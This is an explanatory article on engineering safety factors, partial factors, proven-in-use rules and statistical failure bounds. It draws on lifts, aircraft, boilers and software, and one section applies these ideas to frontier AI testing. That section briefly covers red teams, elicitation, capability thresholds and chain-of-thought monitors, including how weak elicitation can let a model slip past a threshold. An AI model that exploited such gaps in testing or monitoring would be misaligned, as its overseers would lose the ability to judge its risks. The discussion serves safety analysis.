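# Safety margins and proven designs in AI development

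## What are safety margins, proven designs and conservative standards?

A safety margin is the distance engineers keep between a system's expected operation and the point where it fails or becomes unacceptably dangerous. Bridges, aircraft, boilers and nuclear reactors have safety margins, and for many of them a law or an industry code sets the minimum. Engineers usually also prefer proven designs, which have already worked under similar conditions, and follow conservative standards, which err towards safety where engineers don't know enough to be exact. Companies that build advanced AI systems now face related decisions about how much margin to keep and how much evidence to require before relying on a new method.

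### A lift and its ropes

The steel ropes that hold up a passenger lift are far stronger than they seem to need to be. Engineers describe this margin with a safety factor, the ratio of the load a system can bear to the load its designers expect. The European lift standard, EN 81-20, requires a safety factor of at least 16 for a lift with two ropes and at least 12 for a lift with more than two, according to Elevator World's *Suspension Means for Lifts*. If the fully loaded car puts at most 5,000 newtons on each rope, roughly the weight of half a tonne, a factor of 12 means that each rope must be able to bear at least 60,000 newtons.

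The safety margin in this example is the difference between those forces, 55,000 newtons. Hansson (2006) explains in *Safe Design* that a safety factor multiplies, while a safety margin adds. The minimum distance that air traffic controllers keep between aircraft, for example, is a margin. But usage varies. In NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022), "margin of safety" means a number that the engineer calculates after applying the required factor. The conference paper *Safety Margins and Design Margins* (2017) distinguishes safety margins, which cover uncertainty about how people will use a product, from design margins, which cover later changes to the design. It notes that people sometimes use the terms interchangeably.

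A strength figure holds only under certain conditions. The operating envelope is the range of conditions for which tests or experience have shown a design to be safe, and for a lift it includes the rated load and the rated speed. The Pennsylvania Code requires a higher cable factor at higher speeds, such as 7.60 at 50 feet per minute and 9.75 at 400 (*34 Pa. Code § 7.56*). In Europe, according to Elevator World, installers may balance a lift's ropes with a chain, a belt or another rope at speeds up to 3 metres per second, but must use a rope above that speed. A chain's good record in slow lifts doesn't show that it would be safe in a fast one.

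A proven design is one whose safety is supported by tests and a record of use under comparable conditions. Lifts ordinarily use steel rope at least 8 millimetres thick. A manufacturer may also use thinner rope, or a newer type of belt with steel cores inside a polyurethane coating, if a Notified Body first tests it against the same safety requirements. A Notified Body is an independent organisation that a European government has authorised to assess products. The tests for belts include safety factor, breaking load, traction and lifespan, and the approval sets conditions on speed, bending and replacement. The belt has therefore been tested and has stated limits when it enters service, but it has yet to build up a record in daily use. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Factors of Safety for Suspension Wire Ropes* has a similar provision for the fastenings at the rope's end.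 The state may accept types other than the traditional metal socket if the applicant submits tensile and fatigue tests from a qualified laboratory.

A conservative standard is a design rule that errs towards safety where knowledge is incomplete. Under the Pennsylvania Code, for example, an owner who does not know what an existing lift cable is made of must assume that it is iron and rate the lift's capacity accordingly. This keeps the load within what an iron cable can bear, though it gives up some capacity unnecessarily if the cable is actually steel.

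### Required and realised factors

The 12 and the 16 in EN 81-20 are required factors, which are minimums that a rule imposes on a design. The finished lift has a realised factor, which is the actual strength of its ropes divided by the actual load on them. Engineers call both of these "the safety factor", which causes a lot of confusion because the two numbers seldom match. If a designer needs a rope that bears 60,000 newtons to meet the factor of 12, and the nearest one in the catalogue bears 66,000, the realised factor is 13.2. In a complex product, such surpluses can add up to what *Safety Margins and Design Margins* calls overdesign, which makes the product more expensive to buy and often to run.

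The actual safety factor can also fall short of the intended one. Ropes wear at different rates as they bend over pulleys. *Service Life of Steel Wire Suspension Ropes* calculated minimum and actual safety factors for four lift installations and found replacement intervals ranging from 3.5 to 11 years.

A lift can have less than the required safety factor even on the day it opens, with every calculation done correctly. *On the Safety Factor of Suspension Ropes*, by Shen, Shen and colleagues at a lift inspection institute in the Chinese province of Jiangsu, explains how this happens. The 2014 edition of the standard EN 81-20 had designers calculate the factor with the loaded car at the lowest landing, because a rope normally carries the most there. In some layouts, however, the ropes pull at an angle that changes as the car travels, and the force in each rope is greatest when the car is somewhere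 else in the shaft, so the factor there can be below the required value. Shen and colleagues proposed calculating at the worst position instead. The formula of the California Department of Industrial Relations already uses the largest static load with the car at any position.

### How safety factors entered the codes

Builders have added extra strength since antiquity, but explicit safety factors seem to have become common only in the nineteenth century. Hansson traces the term to an 1858 manual by the engineer W. J. M. Rankine, and reports that the German railway engineer Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. Some engineers were probably using numbers earlier. After a cast-iron railway bridge at Chester, in England, broke under a train in 1847 and killed five people, a Royal Commission looked into the use of iron in railway structures and asked bridge designers what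 factor to use. According to some lecture notes, *1849-1850 Royal Commission bridge safety factor study*, which are a weak source, their answers ranged from three to seven and the Commission chose six.

Nobody claimed that these figures came from a theory. Stromeyer, an engineer, later wrote that his predecessors had adopted the phrase "factor of safety" to inspire confidence in iron structures when these were still new, but that among themselves it meant "measure of our ignorance". Still, the figures followed a pattern. An old table of recommended values, *Safe Or Working Stresses For Cast Iron Wrought Iron And Steel*, gives a cast-iron pillar a factor of 6 under a steady load, 8 if it has to withstand vibration and 10 if it might be struck from the side.

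Steam boilers show how a disaster can lead to safety rules. Thousands of them exploded in the United States and Europe in the nineteenth century, according to a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), and most of these accidents drew only local attention. In March 1905, an old backup boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and brought the building down, killing 58 people according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. Massachusetts appointed a five-man board, which published boiler rules in 1908. ASME began work on its own code in 1911 and published it in 1914–15. It was the first comprehensive standard for boilers and pressure vessels, according to Invention & Technology's *ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code*. A society's code becomes legally binding only when a government adopts it, which governments often do. Minnesota, Michigan and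 Kansas City are among the states and cities that have written ASME's *Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators* (2004) into law.

Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, trace the aircraft safety factor of 1.5 to US military requirements from 1930, which at first applied it only to tail loads, and to a 1934 design handbook. No statistics supported the number at the time. Engineers adopted it because aircraft whose designs implied a factor of about 1.5 were flying safely. US civil regulations still prescribe it as the default.

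The practice spread beyond structures. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* describes how Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed in 1954 to set the acceptable daily intake of a food additive at one hundredth of a dose that did no harm to laboratory animals. Regulators still widely use the factor of 100.

Safety factors can also fall. The lecture notes that give a factor of six for the bridges of 1850 give 1.67 for modern structures. Some of the decline reflects better knowledge of materials and loads. But the blog post *Factors of safety* (2025) notes that a long run of success can also persuade people that past designs were too cautious and that the factor can safely come down a little. Codes have also replaced the single factor with what *A history of the safety factors* (2011) calls complex systems of partial factors,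 in which loads and materials, for example, can each have their own.

### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on frontier models. People use them to answer questions and write software, and increasingly as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with tools such as a web browser.

A developer trains a frontier model instead of specifying it in detail the way a bridge designer specifies a girder. The developer starts with a neural network, a program whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and feeds it an enormous amount of text. At each point the network predicts the next fragment of text. A training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The developer then trains the network on narrower material: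 sample answers, people's ratings of good and bad replies, and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers. The developer chose the data, the size of the network and the goal of the training, but nobody decided what each number should do, and researchers can so far interpret only parts of the result. A maker of steel rope can calculate its breaking load from the grade of steel and the number of wires before testing a sample, whereas an AI developer mostly has to run the model to see what it does.

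Much therefore depends on testing before release. Developers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, and hire red teams, people who try to provoke harmful behaviour. They also test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone to make a biological weapon. Outside organisations sometimes repeat part of this work. A series of trials can support a failure bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the evidence at a stated level of confidence, but such tests cannot show that a model never fails.

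Many developers tie their precautions to capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the harm of a failure, such as filtering dangerous requests, limiting who gets access, or monitoring what users and models do. This approach depends on measuring ability correctly, which is difficult. A model that fails a task when a tester simply asks may succeed with better instructions, the right software tools or a hundred attempts. Drawing out a model's full ability during a test is called elicitation. If testers do too little of it, the score will be too low, and the model may cross a threshold without triggering the stronger safeguards.

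A developer who thinks a model is ready can explain why in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Many developers also choose a staged release, in which the system gets more users or tasks at each stage, with a review each time.

### The choice between old and new methods

AI developers often change how they train, test or guard their models, and many of these changes affect safety. A developer may have a method that has worked so far when a cheaper, faster or more capable alternative appears that hardly anyone has tested. The developer then has to decide whether to switch, and on what evidence.

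The choice takes many forms:

- Many models write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer, and monitors can check it for signs of trouble. A newer design might reason faster and leave no text to check.
- A company whose staff approve each risky action by an AI agent could pass the approvals to a second model at a fraction of the cost.
- A small new filter could replace one that red teams have attacked for a year.

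A lift maker who wants to replace steel rope with coated belt is in a similar position, but has a fixed list of properties to test and a required safety factor to meet. The older option is not always safer. The new filter may well stop attacks that got past the old one, but the developer cannot know until someone has tested it properly.

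## Why do engineers build in a margin, and how do they decide its size?

A designer calculates what load a part will carry and what load would break it, and either number can be wrong. Hansson lists five sources of failure that engineers use safety factors to guard against:

- The load turns out higher than the designer foresaw.
- The material turns out weaker than the designer assumed.
- The theory of how the part fails is imperfect.
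- The part fails in a way that nobody knew was possible.
- Somebody makes a mistake, for example in the design.

Engineers can often measure how much loads and materials vary. A steel mill can pull hundreds of samples apart and record the force at which each one breaks. But testing more samples won't show that the designer used the wrong formula. As Hansson points out, a calculation can hardly correct for the chance that it is wrong, so the margin has to cover that chance too.

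In *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006) compared safety factors in engineering and toxicology. They found no sign that engineers and toxicologists had ever discussed safety factors with each other, although the two fields face similar problems. They distinguished variability, which statistics can describe, from uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough. The factor of 100 used in toxicology covers both. Toxicologists commonly explain it as a factor of 10 because people may be more sensitive than laboratory animals, multiplied by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The first 10 mostly covers uncertainty about how well a rat stands in for a person, which further study can reduce, and the second covers variability between people.

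Both fields also face countervailing risks, where a larger margin against one danger adds to another. Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, describes side effects of this kind in buildings. If a code requires more strength, beams get bigger and heavier, and the structure has to carry the extra weight. The designer may also switch to thicker reinforcing bars whose steel is on average slightly weaker, so the real strength may hardly rise.

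### The load and capacity model

The simplest way to connect a safety factor with a chance of failure is to treat the capacity of a part and the load on it as two quantities that each vary around an average. The part fails if the load exceeds the capacity. Engineers describe the spread of each quantity by its standard deviation, and the square of the standard deviation is the variance. Köhler (2021), in *Aspects of Structural Safety*, a university course text, gives the standard measure of how far such a part is from failure:

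reliability index = (mean capacity − mean load) / √(variance of capacity + variance of load)

The top line is the average gap between capacity and load, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of that gap. An index of 3 means that the gap would have to fall three standard deviations below its average before the part failed. If capacity and load vary independently and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the index gives the probability of failure, which is 16% for an index of 1, 2.3% for 2 and 0.13% for 3.

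Suppose a part can bear 150 units on average and the average load is 100, which gives a safety factor of 1.5. If the standard deviations are 15 for the capacity and 10 for the load, the denominator of the index is √(225 + 100), or about 18. The index is then 50/18, or about 2.8, which gives the part a 0.3% chance of failing. The table shows what happens when the spread doubles.

| Mean capacity | Mean load | Standard deviations | Safety factor | Reliability index | Chance of failure |
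|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 15 and 10 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.3% |
| 150 | 100 | 30 and 20 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 8% |
| 200 | 100 | 30 and 20 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.3% |

If the spread doubles, the same factor of 1.5 leaves a chance of failure about thirty times as high, and the designer needs a factor of 2 to get back to 0.3%. This assumes the stronger part varies no more than the weaker one. If its standard deviation grows in proportion to its strength, from 30 to 40, a factor of 2 leaves a 1.3% chance of failure, and the designer needs a factor of about 2.5 to get back to 0.3%.

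"The load" in this model means the highest load in a stated period, such as one year or the fifty-year life of a building. A longer period raises both the peak load and the chance of failure. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, warns that statements about a structure's reliability are practically meaningless without a stated period.

### Partial factors

An engineer knows the weight of a concrete floor quite accurately, but knows much less about the strongest wind of the next fifty years. A single safety factor doesn't account for such differences in uncertainty, so modern building codes give each kind of load and each material its own partial factor. The committee that writes the code does the probability calculations in advance, and the designer only has to multiply or divide by the factors.

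Köhler works through an example with a beam six metres long. It carries a steady load of 2 newtons per millimetre along its length and a variable load at the middle whose yearly maximum averages 10,000 newtons. The material has an average strength of 200 megapascals. The standard deviations are 15% of the average for the steady load, 40% for the variable load and 10% for the strength. The calculation then goes as follows:

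1. The code writers choose a target reliability index. Here it is 4.2 for one year, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 75,000.
2. They fix a characteristic value for each quantity, which is a cautious but not extreme figure. For the strength they take 167 megapascals, which 95% of the material exceeds. For the variable load they take 16,600 newtons, which the yearly maximum exceeds about once in twenty years. For the steady load, which varies little, they simply take the average.
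3. They calculate a more severe design value for each quantity, by moving away from the average in the dangerous direction. The distance depends on the target index, on how much the quantity varies and on how much it contributes to the total variation. The strength falls to 141 megapascals, the variable load rises to 21,700 newtons and the steady load rises to 2.2 newtons per millimetre.
4. They compare the design values with the characteristic values. The ratios are the partial factors: 1.18 for the strength, 1.31 for the variable load and 1.10 for the steady load.

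A designer who uses these factors divides the characteristic strength by 1.18, multiplies the loads by 1.31 and 1.10, and makes the beam just large enough to pass. The beam then meets the target without the designer calculating any probabilities. In Köhler's calculation, a single factor between average strength and average load would have to be 2.51 to reach the same result.

These numbers apply only to a six-metre beam. In a longer beam the steady load matters more, so the same factors give a slightly different reliability. Code writers can't publish a new set of factors for every length, so they look for one set that comes close to the target over a range of structures. Köhler does this for beams of different lengths, with three partial factors and with one overall factor. His squared deviations from the target index add up to 0.026 for the partial factors and 1.88 for the single factor.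 The single factor makes some beams much safer than the target and others less safe, and adjusting it can only raise or lower the reliability of all the beams together.

The Eurocodes, the European building standards, simplify the third step further by using fixed weights of 0.8 for the main strength and 0.7 for the main load. In principle, every structure needs its own analysis, because how much a quantity contributes to the total variation depends on the structure. Köhler shows that the fixed pair is slightly larger than an exact calculation would give, so the result is conservative for a wide range of cases.

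To set the target, Thoft-Christensen recommends calculating the failure probabilities of parts built under the existing codes and taking a weighted average, provided that even the least reliable parts have performed satisfactorily. A code built this way keeps the overall level of safety that earlier engineers reached by experience, although it looks more scientific than the old rules. The Eurocodes set a standard index of 3.8 over fifty years, which means a failure probability of a little under 1 in 10,000. They raise the index to 4.3 where failure would have serious consequences and lower it to 3.3 where the consequences would be slight. Vrouwenvelder notes that in theory the target should also depend on what the extra safety costs, and that the Eurocodes leave this out.

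The Nordic Committee on Building Regulations also bases its targets on how a structure fails. They are a hundred times stricter for a part that snaps or buckles than for one that stretches and still has strength in reserve, since people can often see the stretching and get out. According to Thoft-Christensen, engineers should treat the Nordic targets as notional figures for comparing designs, not as forecasts of how many buildings will collapse.

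### Why aircraft use a factor of about 1.5

Lift ropes in Europe need a safety factor of at least 12, while most aircraft structures have a factor of 1.5. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets 1.5 as the default for large aeroplanes, and small aeroplanes and large helicopters have had the same default.

Part of the explanation is that there is already some caution in both the load and the strength before the factor of 1.5 is applied. Aircraft designers start from the limit load, which the eCFR, the online edition of the US regulations, defines as the maximum load expected in service. They multiply it by 1.5 to get the ultimate load, which the structure must generally withstand for at least three seconds, according to SKYbrary's *Ultimate Load*. They then compare the ultimate load with the minimum strength the material might have, as Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure* advises builders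 of light aircraft to do. Köhler's beam shows how much this caution matters, because an engineer could truthfully describe its margin as either 2.5 or about 1.5. Its average strength is 2.5 times what the average load requires, but its characteristic strength is only about 1.5 times what the characteristic loads require.

Aircraft engineers also know their loads and structures unusually well. Modlin and Zipay report that in the 1920s and early 1930s, designers considered only three flight attitudes and spread the loads over the wing without regard to aerodynamics. Today a manufacturer must check its load calculations against measurements in flight, unless it can show that its methods are reliable. It can also test a real airframe on the ground by loading it up to the ultimate load. In the load and capacity model, such tests reduce the standard deviations. In the table above, halving the spread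 let the designer reduce the factor from 2 to 1.5 at the same risk.

Inspection also helps, because it continues after the structure has entered service. In Vrouwenvelder's account, an engineer can recalculate the reliability of a steel structure after looking for fatigue cracks, which grow under repeated loading. The result depends on how likely the method is to find a crack and how accurately it measures one, since a crack that measures 3 millimetres may really be 4. In his example, the reliability index rises straight after the inspection because the engineer now knows more. Some years later it is lower than originally forecast, because the crack was worse than expected. An inspection therefore justifies a small safety factor only if somebody acts on what it finds. The most direct check is a proof load, a heavy test load applied to the finished structure, though Vrouwenvelder recommends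 thinking carefully about what remains uncertain even then.

Aerospace engineers use larger factors where they know less. Kitplanes mentions 2.0 for composites, materials made of fibres set in resin. NASA handles extra factors for fittings, buckling and uncertain loads separately from its basic ones. Spacecraft can have lower factors, and Zipay, Modlin and Larsen report in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* that various spacecraft have used 1.4. Engineers have a strong reason to keep factors low, since every kilogram of unneeded structure takes the place of fuel, passengers or cargo.

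The lift factor of 12 compares the rope's breaking strength with a static load. Ropes also bend over pulleys thousands of times and wear out, so much of the 12 presumably covers things that an aircraft engineer would calculate or test separately. A toxicologist who has only animal data knows even less and uses a factor of 100. Differences in knowledge don't fully explain the sizes of these factors, since the aircraft factor of 1.5 came from experience and not from a target probability. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, propose replacing the single factor in aerospace with calibrated factors for loads and strengths, much as building codes have done.

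### Safety factors or calculated risk?

Some engineers wanted to go further and abandon the safety factor altogether. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that because load and strength both vary, their ratio varies too, so a single value of that ratio has no engineering significance of its own. It argues that the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety. The table above supports this, since a factor of 1.5 went with a 0.3% chance of failure in one row and 8% in the next.

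Probabilities also show where caution is wasted. Thoft-Christensen imagines a column that supports six floors, each fully loaded 1% of the time. If the loads change every hour and are independent, the chance that all six floors are ever full at once in fifty years is about one in a million. A designer who adds up the six maximum loads spends money on a situation that will almost certainly never happen, and that money could make another part of the building safer. A good probabilistic method might also give an answer for a completely new kind of structure, where the designer has no record of successful safety factors to copy.

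Failure probabilities are hard to calculate because they depend on the extreme ends of the distributions. Engineers have plenty of data on ordinary steel and ordinary winds, but failures come from the rare weak piece and the rare storm. Hansson notes that engineers often can't tell from test data which of several mathematical curves describes a material, and that the curves hardly differ in the middle but can differ enormously at the ends. As a result, the safer the part, the more its calculated risk depends on which curve the engineer chooses. In the load and capacity model, a part with a safety factor of 1.5 and standard deviations equal to 10% of the averages has a 0.28% chance of failure with the normal distribution and a 0.20% chance with the lognormal distribution, a similar curve with a longer upper end. With a factor of 2.5, the chance is about 1 in 80 million with the normal distribution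 and about 1 in 24 billion with the lognormal.

People's behaviour is also hard to put into the calculation. Drivers with better brakes sometimes drive faster or brake later, and nobody could have assigned a meaningful probability to that before the brakes were in use. Hansson illustrates the consequence for design with an imagined ship that is meant to be unsinkable. The risk analysis puts its chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and a sinking without lifeboats would be a disaster.

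I find this convincing for lifeboats, but the argument doesn't tell the engineer where to stop.

The same reasoning would justify a second set of lifeboats in case the first set failed, and then a third. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* accepts that designers always have to balance the danger of too little reserve against the cost of unused reserve. Even rough probabilities help them do this.

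Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure achieves. But most applications involve too much uncertainty for it to produce an objective probability of failure, and engineers need safety factors for dangers that have no meaningful probability. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, also treat safety factors as a practical method for making decisions with incomplete data, and don't claim that the rules define the right decision.

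Engineers who favoured probabilities reached a similar position decades earlier. In *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings* (1972), Galambos called the safety factor and the calculated probability of survival "idealized extremes", since the first implies that engineers can quantify nothing statistically and the second that they can quantify everything. He recommended load factors that code writers derive from both statistics and judgment, which is roughly what partial factors are. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to keep a safeguard when a very low calculated risk seems to make it unnecessary. The case for keeping it is strongest when it is cheap, the possible loss is very large and the low figure depends on untested assumptions.

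### What a margin doesn't cover

The engineers Thorburn and MacArthur believed that the greatest danger to the public was gross error, meaning a major mistake in design or construction. As Europe was introducing its codes with partial factors, they objected that too much emphasis on these factors hides that danger. Adjusting a partial factor changes how economical a structure is and how well it serves its users.

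Thoft-Christensen agrees that gross errors cause the vast majority of structural failures, and shows with an example why a margin protects poorly against them. A steel part has an average strength of 380 newtons per square millimetre, an average load of 230, and a failure probability of 0.13%. If somebody delivers a lower grade of steel with an average strength of 280, the failure probability rises to 16%. The margin still prevents failure in most cases, but the 0.13% figure assumed the stronger steel. To restore the original safety with the weaker steel, the designer would have to make the part about 40% larger, which costs much more than checking the delivery.

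Thoft-Christensen cites similar evidence from a study of 120 building failures. Inexperienced staff accounted for over 60% of the failures, and in about half of all cases the main cause was that people didn't understand the relevant design concepts. He adds that longer and more complicated codes can lead to mistakes, so a simple rule that wastes a little material may be better. Thorburn and MacArthur's objection is a good reason to spend more on training and checking, but it doesn't show that margins matter little. Gross errors may cause most failures partly because existing margins already handle most ordinary variation.

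Shared causes are another problem. Suppose a building has two pumps, and each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million attempts. If the same fault always stops both, they fail together once in 1,000 attempts and the second pump adds nothing. Köhler uses these two extremes as bounds when engineers don't know how closely the failures are connected. Here the bounds differ by a factor of 1,000. The column supporting six floors has the same problem, because a public event could fill every floor at once.

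The *Titanic* had sixteen watertight compartments and could float with four of them flooded, but a single collision opened more than four. It carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board, because its builders trusted the hull. Hansson contrasts this with the Swedish plan to put nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. The barriers are made of different materials, so whatever corrodes the copper will not necessarily damage the clay or the rock.

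The load and capacity model fits deliberate attacks even less well, because it assumes that the load doesn't depend on the capacity. A storm doesn't get stronger because a wall is thick, but an attacker who sees that a barrier can stop a car may come back with a lorry. Vrouwenvelder lists vandalism and terrorism among the actions that engineers can foresee, but leaves them out of his analysis because the attacker generally aims to produce a load greater than the resistance. A larger margin can still make an attack harder or more expensive, but engineers can't tell much from past loads about whether it will be enough.

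Finally, a structure can fail in a way that nobody modelled. Early engineers did not know about metal fatigue, so they calculated whether a part could bear its heaviest load, but not whether it could survive a million smaller ones. A large safety factor against a single heavy load doesn't necessarily prevent fatigue. Thoft-Christensen also mentions brittle fracture and the decay of concrete made with high-alumina cement. He thinks that engineers cannot prevent kinds of failure they know nothing about, and that they learn about them by investigating the first accidents.

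Vrouwenvelder considers completely unknown hazards very rare, and worries more about hazards that designers forget or underestimate. The usual defence against both is robustness, which means that local damage does not bring down the whole structure. For example, a designer can check whether a building would stand with one column removed, without asking what might destroy the column or how likely that is.

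## When does a design count as proven?

An engineer can support a claim that a design is safe with analysis, tests or a record of use. Each can reveal problems that the others miss.

Analysis means calculating or proving how the design will behave. It can cover conditions that are too rare or too dangerous to test, and for a small program a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that a proof applies to a formal description of the product, and the real product may differ from it. A bridge designer can allow for a faulty model by making the bridge stronger, but a programmer usually has no equivalent, because software fails on particular combinations of inputs and a program that handles one number correctly may crash on the next. Analysis also gets harder as more parts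 interact, so Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, advise engineers to limit the number of interacting parts.

Tests show how the real product behaves, including effects that the analyst left out. But they cover only the conditions that the testers thought of and could afford to test, and a short test provides little evidence about rare failures.

A record of use comes from real conditions and can cover far more hours than any laboratory could pay to test. But it builds up only after the product has started putting people at risk, and conditions can change in the meantime. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, estimate that the machines had given about 50,000 treatments before the first incident. One of the faults,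 present from the start, appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the fault became more likely to appear as they gained experience.

### What the rules for reactors and control systems require

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out design requirements for nuclear power plants in *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*. Equipment that matters for safety should preferably have a design already proven in equivalent applications. Otherwise, it must be of high quality and use qualified and tested technology. A designer who introduces an unproven feature or departs from established practice must show that doing so is safe through research, performance tests with specific acceptance criteria, or experience from other relevant applications. The feature must also be tested as far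 as practicable before it enters service and monitored afterwards.

These requirements allow new designs, but the designer has to make up for the missing track record with other evidence. The IAEA notes in a draft guide that plants with innovative technology have had less regulatory scrutiny and operating experience than proven designs, and that less is known about them, even if they also use familiar components.

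IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, is more specific. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that works continuously, SIL 1 allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 less than one per 100 million. A company can use a component that its maker did not develop under the standard if the component is "proven in use". According to the 61508 Association (2023), the company needs at least:

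- a formal system for collecting failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones
- a way of assessing from the data whether the component is reliable enough and suits its intended use
- evidence that the new application is clearly comparable to the old one
- recorded hours in use
- evidence about the manufacturer's management, quality and configuration.

Even a design with a very good record must meet other requirements. *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*, a help page from the industrial controls maker Omron, lists some of these, including calculating the rate of dangerous random hardware failures and meeting the rules on how the system behaves when it detects a fault.

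Schäbe and Braband add that after a bug fix, engineers usually have to treat the component as a different one. They also report that the standard requires 300,000 operating hours without a dangerous failure for a SIL 1 claim. That is about six times what the Therac-25 had before its first accident, if each treatment counts as an hour.

### The failure bound

The figure of 300,000 hours matches a simple statistical rule. Suppose a component has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. It survives one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a long run without failure would be very unlikely. The 95% failure bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

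(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a component completes *n* trials without failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 3/*n*, which is 3% after 100 trials and 0.3% after 1,000. The same rule works for hours, so 300,000 failure-free hours give a bound of one failure per 100,000 hours, which is the SIL 1 limit. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/*n*. If the component fails once during the trials, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

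Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that if the true failure rate were higher than the bound of 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5%. This does not mean that the true rate is below the bound with 95% probability. The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate, since a perfect component would get the same 3/*n*.

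Civil aviation requires the most critical aircraft systems to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a much stricter target than SIL 1. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The table shows how much failure-free operation different targets need at 95% confidence.

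| Target failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running day and night | Fleet logging 3 million hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 10 years |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 1,000 years |

Some standards accept far fewer hours than this. According to Schäbe and Braband, the railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation over at least two years for SIL 3 and SIL 4, together with a safety analysis and detailed documentation. A million failure-free hours give an upper bound of three failures per million hours, which is thirty times the highest rate that SIL 3 allows, so most of the confidence has to come from the safety analysis.

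The rule also holds only if the trials are independent and representative of real use. An engineer learns little more from a thousand tests on nearly identical inputs than from one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

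### Why testing alone cannot prove very low failure rates

Software does not wear out, and its faults are present from the start. But its inputs vary unpredictably, so its failures look random and engineers can describe them with a rate. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked how long it would take to measure that rate for a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy would run for an average of more than 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take about 114 years.

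One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The most troublesome bugs tend to appear first, so each later one takes longer to find and improves the program less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failure.

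Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and let the three versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs every second. Butler and Finelli calculate that the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in any hour if the failures are independent, but the chance could be as high as 1 in 100 if they are not. Knight and Leveson tested independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who never met can still make mistakes in the same place. Engineers would need the same impossibly long tests as before to show that joint failures are rare enough.

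Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing would be enough. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had since made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

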